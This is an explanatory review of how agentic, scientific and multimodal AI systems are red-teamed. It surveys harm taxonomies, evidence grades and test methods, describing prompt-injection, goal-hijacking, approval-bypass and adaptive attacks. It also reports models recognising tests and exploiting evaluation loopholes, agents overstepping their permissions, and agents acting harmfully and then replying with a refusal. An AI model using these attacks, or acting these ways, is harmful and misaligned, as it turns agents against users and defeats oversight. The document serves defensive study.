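# Red-teaming agentic, scientific and multimodal AI systems: the harms expected and the evidence for them

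## What is red-teaming, and what is new about these systems?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find harms it can cause, so that its makers can act before someone else finds them. In artificial intelligence (AI), the attackers may be company staff, outside specialists, paid members of the public or other AI models. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming language models, adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers: "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Unlike an ordinary user, the tester wants the bad behaviour to appear. Red-teaming also differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares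 benchmark-style evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to finding bugs and writing new tests for them.

### From war games to language models

Red-teaming comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Verma and colleagues begin their account with American Cold War simulations of the 1960s, in which the red side stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use red teams to test classified computer systems, and during the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to test their own defences in much the same way.

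Red-teaming of language models began in earnest in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot and used a classifier (a model trained to sort text) to pick out the offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. When the researchers trained the questioning model to provoke offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word, so training had narrowed the attack to one weakness. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) still described automated attackers as tending to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that fail.

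At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) instead recruited people for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Their 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Models trained on human ratings of their answers were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other types showed no such trend. The researchers let the attackers decide what counted as "harmful", and about 50 workers supplied some 80% of the attacks. The results therefore describe what a small number of prolific people without known specialist training could provoke in short text conversations. This makes them a poor guide to the risk from a system that can send money or design a protein, though they reflect the risk from a 2022 chatbot fairly well.

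OpenAI first brought in outside specialists to red-team its image generator DALL-E 2, also in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company has run such campaigns since. Its staff first decide which areas matter, then choose testers with suitable expertise. They prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for the language model GPT-4, and misleading pictures and bias for DALL-E 3. They also choose which version to test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows the worst the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Testing a late version shows which risks remain despite the safeguards. The company then uses the testers' best prompts as seeds for automated tests that it can rerun easily. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the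 seeds and a GPT-4 classifier to check how each one was handled.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of red-teaming. Results become outdated as a product changes, the work is expensive, publishing an attack can help other attackers, and testers need more and more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The paper is a company's account of its own practice, and its arguments rely on selected examples.

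### Threat models: the case of an email assistant

A red team needs a threat model, which is a statement of who causes the harm, what access they have, what they want and what counts as success. Ahmad and colleagues ask, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Verma and colleagues order attacks by how much access they require, from typing into an application, which anyone can do, to tampering with training data, which is more likely the work of an insider or a state.

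When a person uses an assistant that can read their inbox, search their files and send mail in their name, at least four different things can go wrong.

| Case | Who causes the harm | What they control | What a tester looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user, who wants to defraud other people | The instructions to the assistant | The assistant writes fraudulent messages that its developer trained it to refuse |
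| Indirect prompt injection | A stranger, who wants the user's private mail | The text of one incoming message | The assistant follows the stranger's hidden instructions and forwards the mail |
| Mistake | Nobody on purpose | Nothing | The assistant sends a contract to the wrong one of two people called Martin |
| Unrequested act | The assistant, with no attacker involved | The permissions the user has granted | Asked to summarise a dispute with a supplier, the assistant cancels the order |

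A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the adversary, and the victims are usually other people. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent acts against its user. The user has asked for nothing improper, so a filter that inspects only the user's request will find nothing to block. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early account of how someone who writes text that an application retrieves and feeds to a language model can influence what the model does, without any access to the user's account.

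Mistakes and unrequested acts are hard to tell apart. An assistant that sends a contract to the wrong Martin has made a mistake, while one that cancels an order without authority may do so flawlessly. Greater accuracy would prevent the first problem, but the second requires narrower permissions or a model that keeps to its instructions. A tester needs the full record of instructions and permissions to tell which occurred. The 2023 American executive order on AI was broad enough to cover both, since its definition of AI red-teaming, which Ahmad and colleagues reproduce, includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" alongside misuse.

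The same outcome can also come from any of the four causes. If private mail reaches an outsider, the user may have stolen it from an employer, a stranger may have planted an instruction, the assistant may have confused two addresses, or the assistant may have decided unprompted that the outsider should know. If a test records only the leak, its readers cannot know what to fix.

### Agents, scientific systems and multimodal systems

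A chat model returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Much of the early work on red-teaming assumed this arrangement.

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or operating a computer. Its harness is the software around it, which supplies its tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Agents act as well as answer, so the harm may be a deleted file or a payment that leaves no trace in the final answer, and a red team that reads only the conversation will miss much of what the agent has done. Agents also take in outside material, such as web pages, documents and messages from people the user has never met. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that over 100 experts helped to prepare, warn that autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage.

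Scientific systems add specialist help, design and laboratory work. A research agent carries out tasks such as searching literature, analysing data or planning experiments. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data that proposes or evaluates proteins, genomes or similar objects. Its output may be a sequence or structure that a lay tester cannot interpret. The central measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook, even if the transcript looks alarming. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to judge how far material barriers still hold back a would-be weapon maker, so even a fluent, correct answer does not show that the user could cause harm. Scientific systems can also cause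 harm that nobody intends, for instance when a student trusts and follows a wrong protocol.

Multimodal models take in or produce images, sound or video as well as text. Each medium a model takes in gives attackers another channel, and a safeguard tuned on written requests may not detect the same request in a picture or a recording. The new element in these models' output is convincing synthetic media. People already use AI-made content for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented. Bengio and colleagues call these harms well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe the harms are.

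Agentic, scientific and multimodal systems overlap. A computer-use agent reads a screen and acts with mouse and keyboard. Many such agents work from screenshots, so they are also multimodal: an advertisement on a web page reaches the model as part of an image, and the model's interpretation of that image determines what it clicks. If the same agent operates the software that runs a laboratory instrument, it is a scientific system too. Bengio and colleagues list the research tools OpenScholar and The AI Scientist-v2 as agents, and the structure predictor AlphaFold 3 under biomolecular models. The label matters little, because the threat model determines which tests apply. A system that belongs to two kinds needs the tests for both, including tests for attacks that start in one and finish in the other.

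### What a test is a test of

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish a model, the trained core that makes predictions or decisions, from a system, which combines one or more models with data inputs, software, hardware and interfaces. Testing one is not enough to judge the other. The email assistant's model might follow a planted instruction nine times in ten, but the harness could still prevent nearly all leaks by requiring the user to confirm every message to a new address. Or the model might rarely follow planted instructions, but a badly written connector could still expose one user's mail to another.

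Critics think AI red teams focus too much on the model. Verma and colleagues want tests to cover the whole application. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of the older security practice and says AI teams should also examine the ordinary software around a model. Majumdar and colleagues go furthest. They divide the work into "micro-level" tests of the model and "macro-level" scrutiny of a project across seven stages, from inception to retirement, and complain that companies test what they have already built when they should have questioned the plan. The complaint is persuasive for agents, because whether an email assistant needs the power to delete anything is a design question that testers won't raise by attacking its model. But model tests are still useful, because thousands of products may use the same model and a weakness in it can appear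 in any of them.

Tests also differ in whether they examine capability, propensity or safeguards. Capability is what a system can do when asked, while propensity is what it tends to do unasked. Tests of safeguards check whether refusals, filters, permissions and monitoring hold when somebody tries to get past them. Ahmad and colleagues describe examples of all three from OpenAI's campaigns. For capability, scientists assessed how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. For propensity, testers of GPT-4o's voice functions found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's voice unprompted. For safeguards, testers of DALL-E found a class of indirect wording that got sexual imagery past its filters, and OpenAI addressed the failure before release.

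Confusing a model's capabilities with its usual behaviour or its safeguards leads to bad inferences. A model that refuses every dangerous question may still be able to answer them, which matters as soon as someone finds a jailbreak or removes the safeguards. A model that can deceive may never do so. Errors in capability tests are mostly underestimates, because a weak harness or a clumsy prompt hides what the model could do with better support. Testers usually measure safeguards by the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack reaches its stated goal. Those two shares can differ widely for the same system. A low rate against a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that safeguards will hold, because a determined attacker will use an adaptive attack, one revised in response to the particular model or defence.

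Propensity is the hardest of the three to test. The tester has to set up a situation, leave the model free to misbehave and hope that it behaves as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion or recognition that it is under test, undermines such tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is not strong evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

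### Five grades of evidence

Claims about harm from AI systems differ in the kind of evidence behind them, so it helps to grade them by how the harm came to be known. A harm is argued, the lowest grade, when someone has given reasons to expect it but nobody has produced it. The full loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, belongs here, although researchers have observed some of its possible ingredients. A harm is demonstrated when someone has made it happen at least once under conditions they chose. *Not what you've signed up for* demonstrated indirect prompt injection in this way, using applications built for the purpose. A harm is measured in a designed test when there is a stated procedure and a count of both attempts and successes, as with the 3.7% figure from Perez and colleagues.

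The two remaining grades concern systems in public use. In the first, testers find a harm in a deployed product, as the prompt-injection researchers also did when they attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. In the second, the harm is seen outside tests. Perez and colleagues describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users provoked in 2016 into sending racist and sexually charged posts to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft then took it down.

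A higher grade means firmer knowledge that a harm can occur, not that the harm is more severe or more frequent. Tay has the best evidence of all the examples here, but it caused only a day's offence and embarrassed the company. The evidence that models could help with a biological weapon is much thinner, yet in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully assist a novice. They were right not to wait for a higher grade, since the top grade would require an actual attack. A reported incident proves that a harm is possible, but estimating how often it occurs takes a measured test, and the resulting rate applies only to the test's conditions. Frequent, visible and fairly minor harms tend to reach high grades quickly, because they leave victims who complain and posts that others can copy. Rare or concealed harms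 may keep low grades for years, however severe they are.

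## Which harms do red teams look for?

Red teams can only test for harms that someone has thought of, and several organisations have published lists of harms they can start from. The main lists for agents come from Microsoft, two security associations and an academic survey. Fewer lists cover scientific systems, and multimodal systems appear mostly as entries in lists on other subjects.

### Microsoft's list of agent failures

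Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products, published its first list of failures in April 2025, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They first interviewed outside developers of agents, then worked with teams across Microsoft to learn what such systems look like. From this they identified five abilities that most agents share: acting autonomously, observing an environment, changing it, remembering, and working with other agents. They then tested existing systems and reviewed code and threat models for possible failures.

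They identified 27 failure modes and sorted them in two ways. Security failures damage the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures typically harm its users or society. Novel failures occur only in agentic systems, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. In agent impersonation, a novel security failure, an attacker adds an agent with the same name as a trusted one, and the system passes work to the impostor. Organisational knowledge loss is a novel safety failure. For example, a firm hands its bookkeeping to an agent, the agent's supplier goes out of business, and nobody on the staff can still produce the accounts. The existing failures include asking a user to approve an agent's email without showing the recipient or the contents.

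When Microsoft launched its list of failure modes in agentic AI, it put failures from its internal red-teaming first among the sources. A year later, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, Microsoft's red team called the list "largely forward-looking" and said it was based on interviews, threat modelling and early operational experience. The later description fits better, because most of the scenarios in the original document are hypothetical and its one worked case study is an attack on the memory of an email assistant.

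The second version came out in June 2026. By then, Microsoft reports, twelve months of attacks on deployed agents had confirmed some predictions, falsified others and turned up failures that nobody had anticipated. The bypassing of human approval, already on the first list, was the failure that the testers exploited most consistently. The announcement does not identify the falsified predictions, which is a pity, because they would help other red teams decide where to stop looking. It does name seven new categories:

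- Agentic supply chain compromise: a component that the agent loads from outside, such as a plugin or prompt template, contains ordinary-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour. The attacker doesn't have to alter any program code.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal, although the attacker has not fully taken over the agent.
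- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it lacks, and the agent that coordinates the work does not check.
- Computer-use agent visual attack: something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for the agent.
- Session context contamination: an attacker introduces material early in a long session that biases later steps, and no single step sets off a safety control.
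- MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the trust built into the protocols that connect agents to tools, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A malicious server may, for example, override the behaviour of trusted ones.
- Capability or architecture disclosure: the agent reveals internal details, such as the names of its tools or the rules that trigger human approval, and so helps an attacker plan the next step.

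These categories overlap. A poisoned tool description could count as supply chain compromise or as MCP abuse, and the visual attack is indirect prompt injection through an image. All seven concern attackers. The year's work added no category for agents that overstep or make mistakes on their own, perhaps because the red teamers were professional attackers.

### How far the other agent lists agree

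OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common weaknesses in web software, published a list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say the list had hundreds of contributors and an expert review board. The ten categories are goal hijacking, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these are "not theoretical risks", but their announcement names an example for only six of the ten, such as a "Replit meltdown" for rogue agents.

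The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, had published a guide to red-teaming agentic AI by June 2025, with Huang (2025) as lead author. The guide grew out of an earlier list of top threats and gives testers procedures to follow. Seven of its twelve categories have close counterparts in OWASP's list: hijacked permissions, manipulated goals, poisoned knowledge bases, manipulated memory, attacks on groups of agents, attacks on the supply chain, and the spread of damage from one compromised agent. The other five are control of critical physical systems, exploitation of hallucinations, exhaustion of resources, "checker-out-of-the-loop" and untraceability. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes "checker-out-of-the-loop" as bypassing safety checks or human oversight during sensitive actions, and untraceability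 as masking where an agent's actions came from. To test for exploited hallucinations, testers feed an agent a fabricated result from an earlier step and check whether the error spreads to other agents, according to the online summary *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*.

The most systematic list is in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026), a survey that extracted 32 families of threat from 66 studies. It describes each family with four sets of labels, which cover the part of the system affected, the boundary through which the threat enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it. If an email assistant obeys an instruction planted in a message, the part affected is reasoning and planning, the boundary is between agent and tool, the property violated is the integrity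 of authorised actions, and the arrangement is a single agent. If one agent poisons a memory that others share, the part affected is memory and knowledge, the boundary is between agents, and the property violated is the integrity of what the agents know.

Using several labels together helps because any one of them can mislead. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments in which an attack crosses the boundary between agents. In one, the attacker redirects what other agents do, and in the other, extracts private data. A list organised by point of entry would group the two together, although their success has to be measured differently. But the labels do not record the order of events, so they cannot describe an attack from start to finish.

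All four lists include memory poisoning, but they were not compiled independently, so their agreement does not amount to four separate findings. Bryan, who led Microsoft's first taxonomy, sat on OWASP's review board with another leader of the same red team. The CSA guide is a joint project with a second OWASP group, and Baek and colleagues consulted OWASP's work for terminology. The number of categories also means little, because it depends on how finely the compilers divide them.

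The lists also tend to focus on attacks. Baek and colleagues include deceptive behaviour by a model only where an adversary induces it, someone deliberately implants it or attackers could exploit it. That limit is sensible for a security survey, but a red team that used only this list could miss an agent that exceeds its authority when nobody is attacking it.

### Scientific and multimodal systems

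The lists for scientific systems put more emphasis on the user's intent and on accidents. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) classifies the risks of AI scientists by user intent, scientific field and kind of damage. The user may seek harm openly, disguise a harmful aim, or have a legitimate aim that leads to harm. The field may be chemical, biological, radiological, physical (such as a robot injuring someone), informational, or an emerging technology. The damage may be to the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy. The paper also identifies weaknesses in an agent's parts, from factual errors in the language model to poor oversight of laboratory tools. It is a position paper, so on its own it provides only the lowest grade of evidence, "argued", for most of these harms.

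*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 94 kinds of risk under 20 headings and attaches tests to the list. The risks fall into three tiers: fundamental risks such as privacy violations and hate, "extended" risks that include science, robots and catastrophe, and risks in particular industries. Under science, it lists the spread of dangerous knowledge, accidents in automated laboratories, contaminated data, loss of research integrity and automated discovery systems that drift from their goals. The science tests are much narrower than that list. They mostly give a model harmful requests in fields such as biology, chemistry and pharmacy, and use another model to judge the answers.

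Tong and colleagues asked 18 models directly for forbidden content, without a jailbreak. In the fundamental content tests, 17 of the 18 models produced it in fewer than 5% of tests. In the science tests, the average was about a quarter. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have trained longest against the risks that people defined first. This is plausible, but the two sets of tests use different questions, so the gap does not show that science is the more dangerous area.

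A test can also measure less than its category's name suggests. Tong and colleagues list five risks of autonomous agents: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, misleading supervisors who cannot check the work, ignoring an order to stop, losing reliability under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, and causing side effects. For the supervision risk, they used GPQA, an existing set of very hard science questions, and reported "violation" rates above 70% for all but one of the models with a result. However, a wrong answer to a hard question is an error, and only weak evidence about how a model behaves when nobody can supervise it.

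Developers' safety frameworks contain much shorter lists, limited to capabilities that could cause severe harm. These commonly include help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each capability, the developer sets a threshold at which it considers stronger safeguards necessary. Tong and colleagues report that the Shanghai AI Laboratory assesses models in seven similar areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion. Because thresholds concern what a model could do, a red team that works only from such a list may never examine the finished product's permissions or approval screens.

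None of these lists centres on images, sound and video. These media appear mainly as ways to attack an agent, as in Microsoft's visual attack or the manipulated cameras and microphones in the survey by Baek and colleagues. Harms from a model's outputs are placed under general headings. Tong and colleagues, for example, put sexual material made without consent under sexual content, and fabricated evidence under misinformation. A team testing an image or voice generator therefore has to compile its own list from several sources.

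### One scheme, by cause

The four causes in the email assistant example can bring these lists together: a user misuses the system, an outsider turns it against its user, the system oversteps without prompting, or it makes a mistake. As a precedent, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from earlier lists, records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk and whether the cause is intentional. Its entries on misuse consistently involve deliberate human action, while those on false information mostly involve unintended action by AI. Its entries on overreliance and loss of privacy include both human and AI causes, and both intended and unintended ones. One kind of harm can have several causes, so a scheme based on cause has to classify particular events.

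| Cause | Agents | Scientific systems | Multimodal systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user misuses the system | A user has an agent find victims and send them fraudulent invoices | A user seeks help to make a chemical weapon | A user makes a sexual image of a real person without their consent |
| An outsider turns it against its user | A poisoned plugin makes an agent send company files to a stranger | A rival plants false data in a source so that a research agent reaches the wrong result | A picture carries instructions that a person does not notice and a screen-reading agent obeys |
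| It oversteps unprompted | Asked for advice about an underperforming employee, an agent dismisses the employee | A laboratory agent runs a hazardous experiment while people are in the room | A voice assistant starts to imitate the user's voice |
| It errs | A scheduling agent favours staff in the United States and gives colleagues elsewhere bad working hours | An agent proposes a compound and overlooks its toxicity | A model misreads the dose on a photographed medicine label |

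The examples of the dismissed employee, the bad working hours and the laboratory experiment come from the scenarios of Bryan and colleagues. No single list covers the whole table well. OWASP's list and the seven additions to Microsoft's list fall mostly in the second row, and developers' thresholds for weapons mainly concern the first.

One can assign an event to a row by asking three questions in order. Did the user want the harm? If not, did someone else try to turn the system against the user? If not, did the system go beyond its instructions or permissions? If all three answers are no, the event is an error.

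When a research agent follows a false instruction in a paper, the harm can be hard to classify. Suppose a scientist asks an agent to plan an experiment, the agent copies the wrong storage temperature from a published method, and a month's samples spoil. If a rival planted the figure for such agents to find, an outsider caused the harm. If the figure was a misprint, the agent erred by trusting it. If the scientist knew the figure was wrong and wanted to sabotage the laboratory, it was misuse. If the agent had permission only to write a plan but ran the experiment using a misprinted temperature, it both erred and overstepped, but under the three questions the harm is classified only as overstepping.

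Fraud is even harder to classify under this scheme. A researcher who made up the method to get published deceived people deliberately but was not targeting this scientist or this agent. Under the three questions, the result counts as an error, though a careful human reader might also have believed the paper.

The usual account of indirect prompt injection does not fully cover this case. Bryan and colleagues attribute that attack to agents' inability to tell instructions from data. Here, telling them apart would not be enough, because a methods section consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. The agent has to judge whether those instructions are correct, for instance by comparing them with a second source. Tang and colleagues list unreliable research sources as a related weakness, but they classify intent only by what the user wants, so their classification omits the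 rival's intent.

A tester can use the same doctored paper to study both misprints and tampering by a rival, since the agent reads the same words either way. But the result won't apply equally well to both, because misprints occur more or less at random, while a rival would choose the figure that does the most damage and a paper the agent is likely to read.

### Likelihood and severity

These lists do not show how likely or how severe each harm is. Huang states that the CSA guide neither assesses nor ranks risks. OWASP's announcement gives no frequencies for the risks it numbers from one to ten, though the numbering looks like a ranking. Microsoft's first list has one entry that covers a user's romantic attachment to an agent and another for an attacker's takeover of an agent.

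The number of studies on a threat doesn't show how common it is. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies with public materials and found that 16 tested single agents, with most attention on prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. They caution that these figures describe only the studies they selected. Researchers may also favour such attacks because they are easy to set up. A threat that few experiments have tested could be rare, or observing it could require running a large group of agents for weeks.

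Microsoft calls its second version "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It advises developers to ask whether each failure can occur in their own system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. For an email assistant that works alone, inter-agent trust escalation does not apply. Session context contamination can still occur if the assistant reads new mail throughout a long session. Its likelihood depends partly on how many strangers can write to that inbox, and its severity depends on what the assistant is allowed to send or delete.

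## How are the tests run, and what do their numbers mean?

Red teams test systems in six main ways. Experts probe a system by hand, members of the public compete to break it, researchers run fixed sets of attacks, engineers build simulated workplaces for agents, AI models search for attacks automatically, and trials compare people who have an AI system with people who don't. The results depend heavily on the method.

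### Tests that rely on people

Expert probing suits harms that nobody has described yet and harms that only a specialist can recognise. A chemist can tell that a well-written protocol would not work, and a security engineer may notice that an email assistant's calendar connector also opens the user's files. But experts are few and follow hunches, so their findings don't give a failure rate. If ten of them find three leaks, the developer learns only that leaks can happen and roughly how. Finding no leaks may only mean that they ran out of time.

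Public competitions bring in far more attackers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helped analyse one with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such contests as a way to see how well systems withstand attack. Competitions suit testing for prompt injection and jailbreaks, because the organisers can define success exactly and reward it. They miss whatever the organisers leave out of the scenarios. The share of attempts that succeed also depends on the competitors' tactics, since some people submit hundreds of careless attempts and others a few polished ones.

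Controlled trials measure uplift by randomly assigning people to do the same task with or without an AI system and comparing the results. One such trial gave novices laboratory tasks. This is the best way to learn whether a model's answers help people complete a task, but it is slow and expensive, and researchers have to use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. If AI help doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A small trial that finds no difference can therefore miss a large relative effect. These trials are also no use for finding rare failures in an agent.

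### Why fixed benchmarks flatter defences

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, simulates banking, workplace messages, travel planning and office work, and pairs users' tasks with prepared attacks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains inserted text meant to redirect the money. Because everyone runs the same tests, a benchmark is good for comparing models and noticing when an update has made one worse. However, developers can train against attacks they have already seen. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, notes that most such benchmarks come with fixed sets of attacks.

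In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, gave an early demonstration and published its modified copy of the benchmark as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, existing attacks hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and new attacks developed by red teamers hijacked it in 81%. The agent is long out of date, so neither number describes a current product. But the same agent was tested both times, so the 11% figure was a poor guide to how it would fare against a motivated attacker.

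In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A defender has to commit to a design and release it, and the attacker can then study it for as long as they like.

More recently, in *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SecOPD, a defence that retrains the model, on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. Five kinds of prepared attack on AgentDojo succeeded 0.52% of the time on average. Two search programs that rewrote their attacks after each failure, with about 250 tries per task, succeeded on 15% and 30% of tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to the defence, because the prepared attacks got one try at each of 420 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, while the searches ran on only 40 pairings. Help Net Security's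 *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against a smaller, unprotected model. Even so, the first result alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

### Simulated workplaces

To see what an agent does, testers need an environment where it can act. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built more than 50 simulated environments across 14 fields of work, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal. The agent sees much the same screens and tools as the real services have, but no real money moves. Testers can reset an environment to any earlier state and replay an attack.

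The accompanying benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. The rest are ordinary tasks that test whether an agent is still useful. In some attacks the user is malicious, and in others a third party plants instructions in a message, a tool or a "skill" (a package of instructions that an agent can load). Each attack has its own judge, a program that inspects the environment afterwards to check, for example, whether an unauthorised payment went through. Seventeen specialists spent over 16,000 hours on the project.

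Checking the environment showed that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. A tester who read only the final reply would have counted a refusal. Chen and colleagues suggest this happens because these agents call several tools in one batch, which leaves them less opportunity to consider what each call will do.

Every agent tested was vulnerable. Planted instructions succeeded most often against Google's kit, at 55.7%, and malicious users succeeded most often against the agent OpenClaw running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 59.6%. The most robust agent, Claude Code, still failed in about a quarter of cases. The platform's own attacking agent had refined the attacks and people had reviewed them, so the rates are a poor guide to what an ordinary inbox contains. But the attacking agent had refined them against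 a stand-in, and attacks fitted to each product might succeed more often. Once published, the attacks also become a fixed set that developers can train against.

Simulated workplaces work well for testing harms that consist of actions, such as deleting files, leaking records or paying the wrong person. They miss harms that depend on a service nobody has simulated or on how real colleagues would respond. A capable model may also notice that the workplace is simulated and behave better as a result.

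### Automated attackers

Some automated attackers search for an attack on one task at a time. One model proposes attacks, another scores how close each came to succeeding, and the program keeps and varies the best ones, which can take hundreds of tries per task. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts attacks on many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This training takes a lot of compute at the start, but the attacker can then produce thousands of attacks with little compute.

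Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that trained attackers tend to repeat themselves. At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had a language model generate many different goals, then rewarded the attacker both for reaching a goal and for using a style unlike its previous attempts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company later used reinforcement learning to attack a released product, the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas.

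When nearly every attack fails, recording only success or failure gives an attacker little to learn from. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) therefore score partial progress. Their program, TrajRed, has a reference list of the tool calls needed for each malicious goal. If stealing a file takes three calls and the agent makes two before stopping, that attack scores higher than one the agent ignored. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, this raised the attack success rate to 77.1%, from 58.3% for the best earlier automatic method. Partial scores are also useful to defenders because they show near misses, such as when an agent fetches a secret file but stops just before sending it.

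Zhu and Yang also used the recorded attacks to build a monitor that steps in when an agent's actions start to resemble them. The monitor cut TrajRed's success rate to zero, but this is limited evidence that it works well, since it had learned from TrajRed's own attacks. A stronger test would use an attacker that knew about the monitor and tried to avoid it.

Automated attackers are suited to testing for any harm that a program can recognise, such as a leaked password or a forbidden payment. They will not discover a harm that nobody has written a goal for, such as a firm forgetting how to keep its own accounts.

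### GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacking model for internal use, in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call it the largest safety training run that anyone has documented. They started from the company's model GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red learned by self-play, which means that it and a group of defending models trained against one another. A round goes as follows:

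1. The training program picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defender to carry it out. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outsider.
2. GPT-Red may change only something that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result or the body of an email. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises.
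3. Automatic checks examine the final attack. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Training then adjusts both models.

Rewarding the defender for finishing the task matters, because a model rewarded only for resisting could learn to give up whenever it read something suspicious. Having several defenders also matters, because in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced nine, the attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

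OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition held in 2025, with the older model GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human competitors in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

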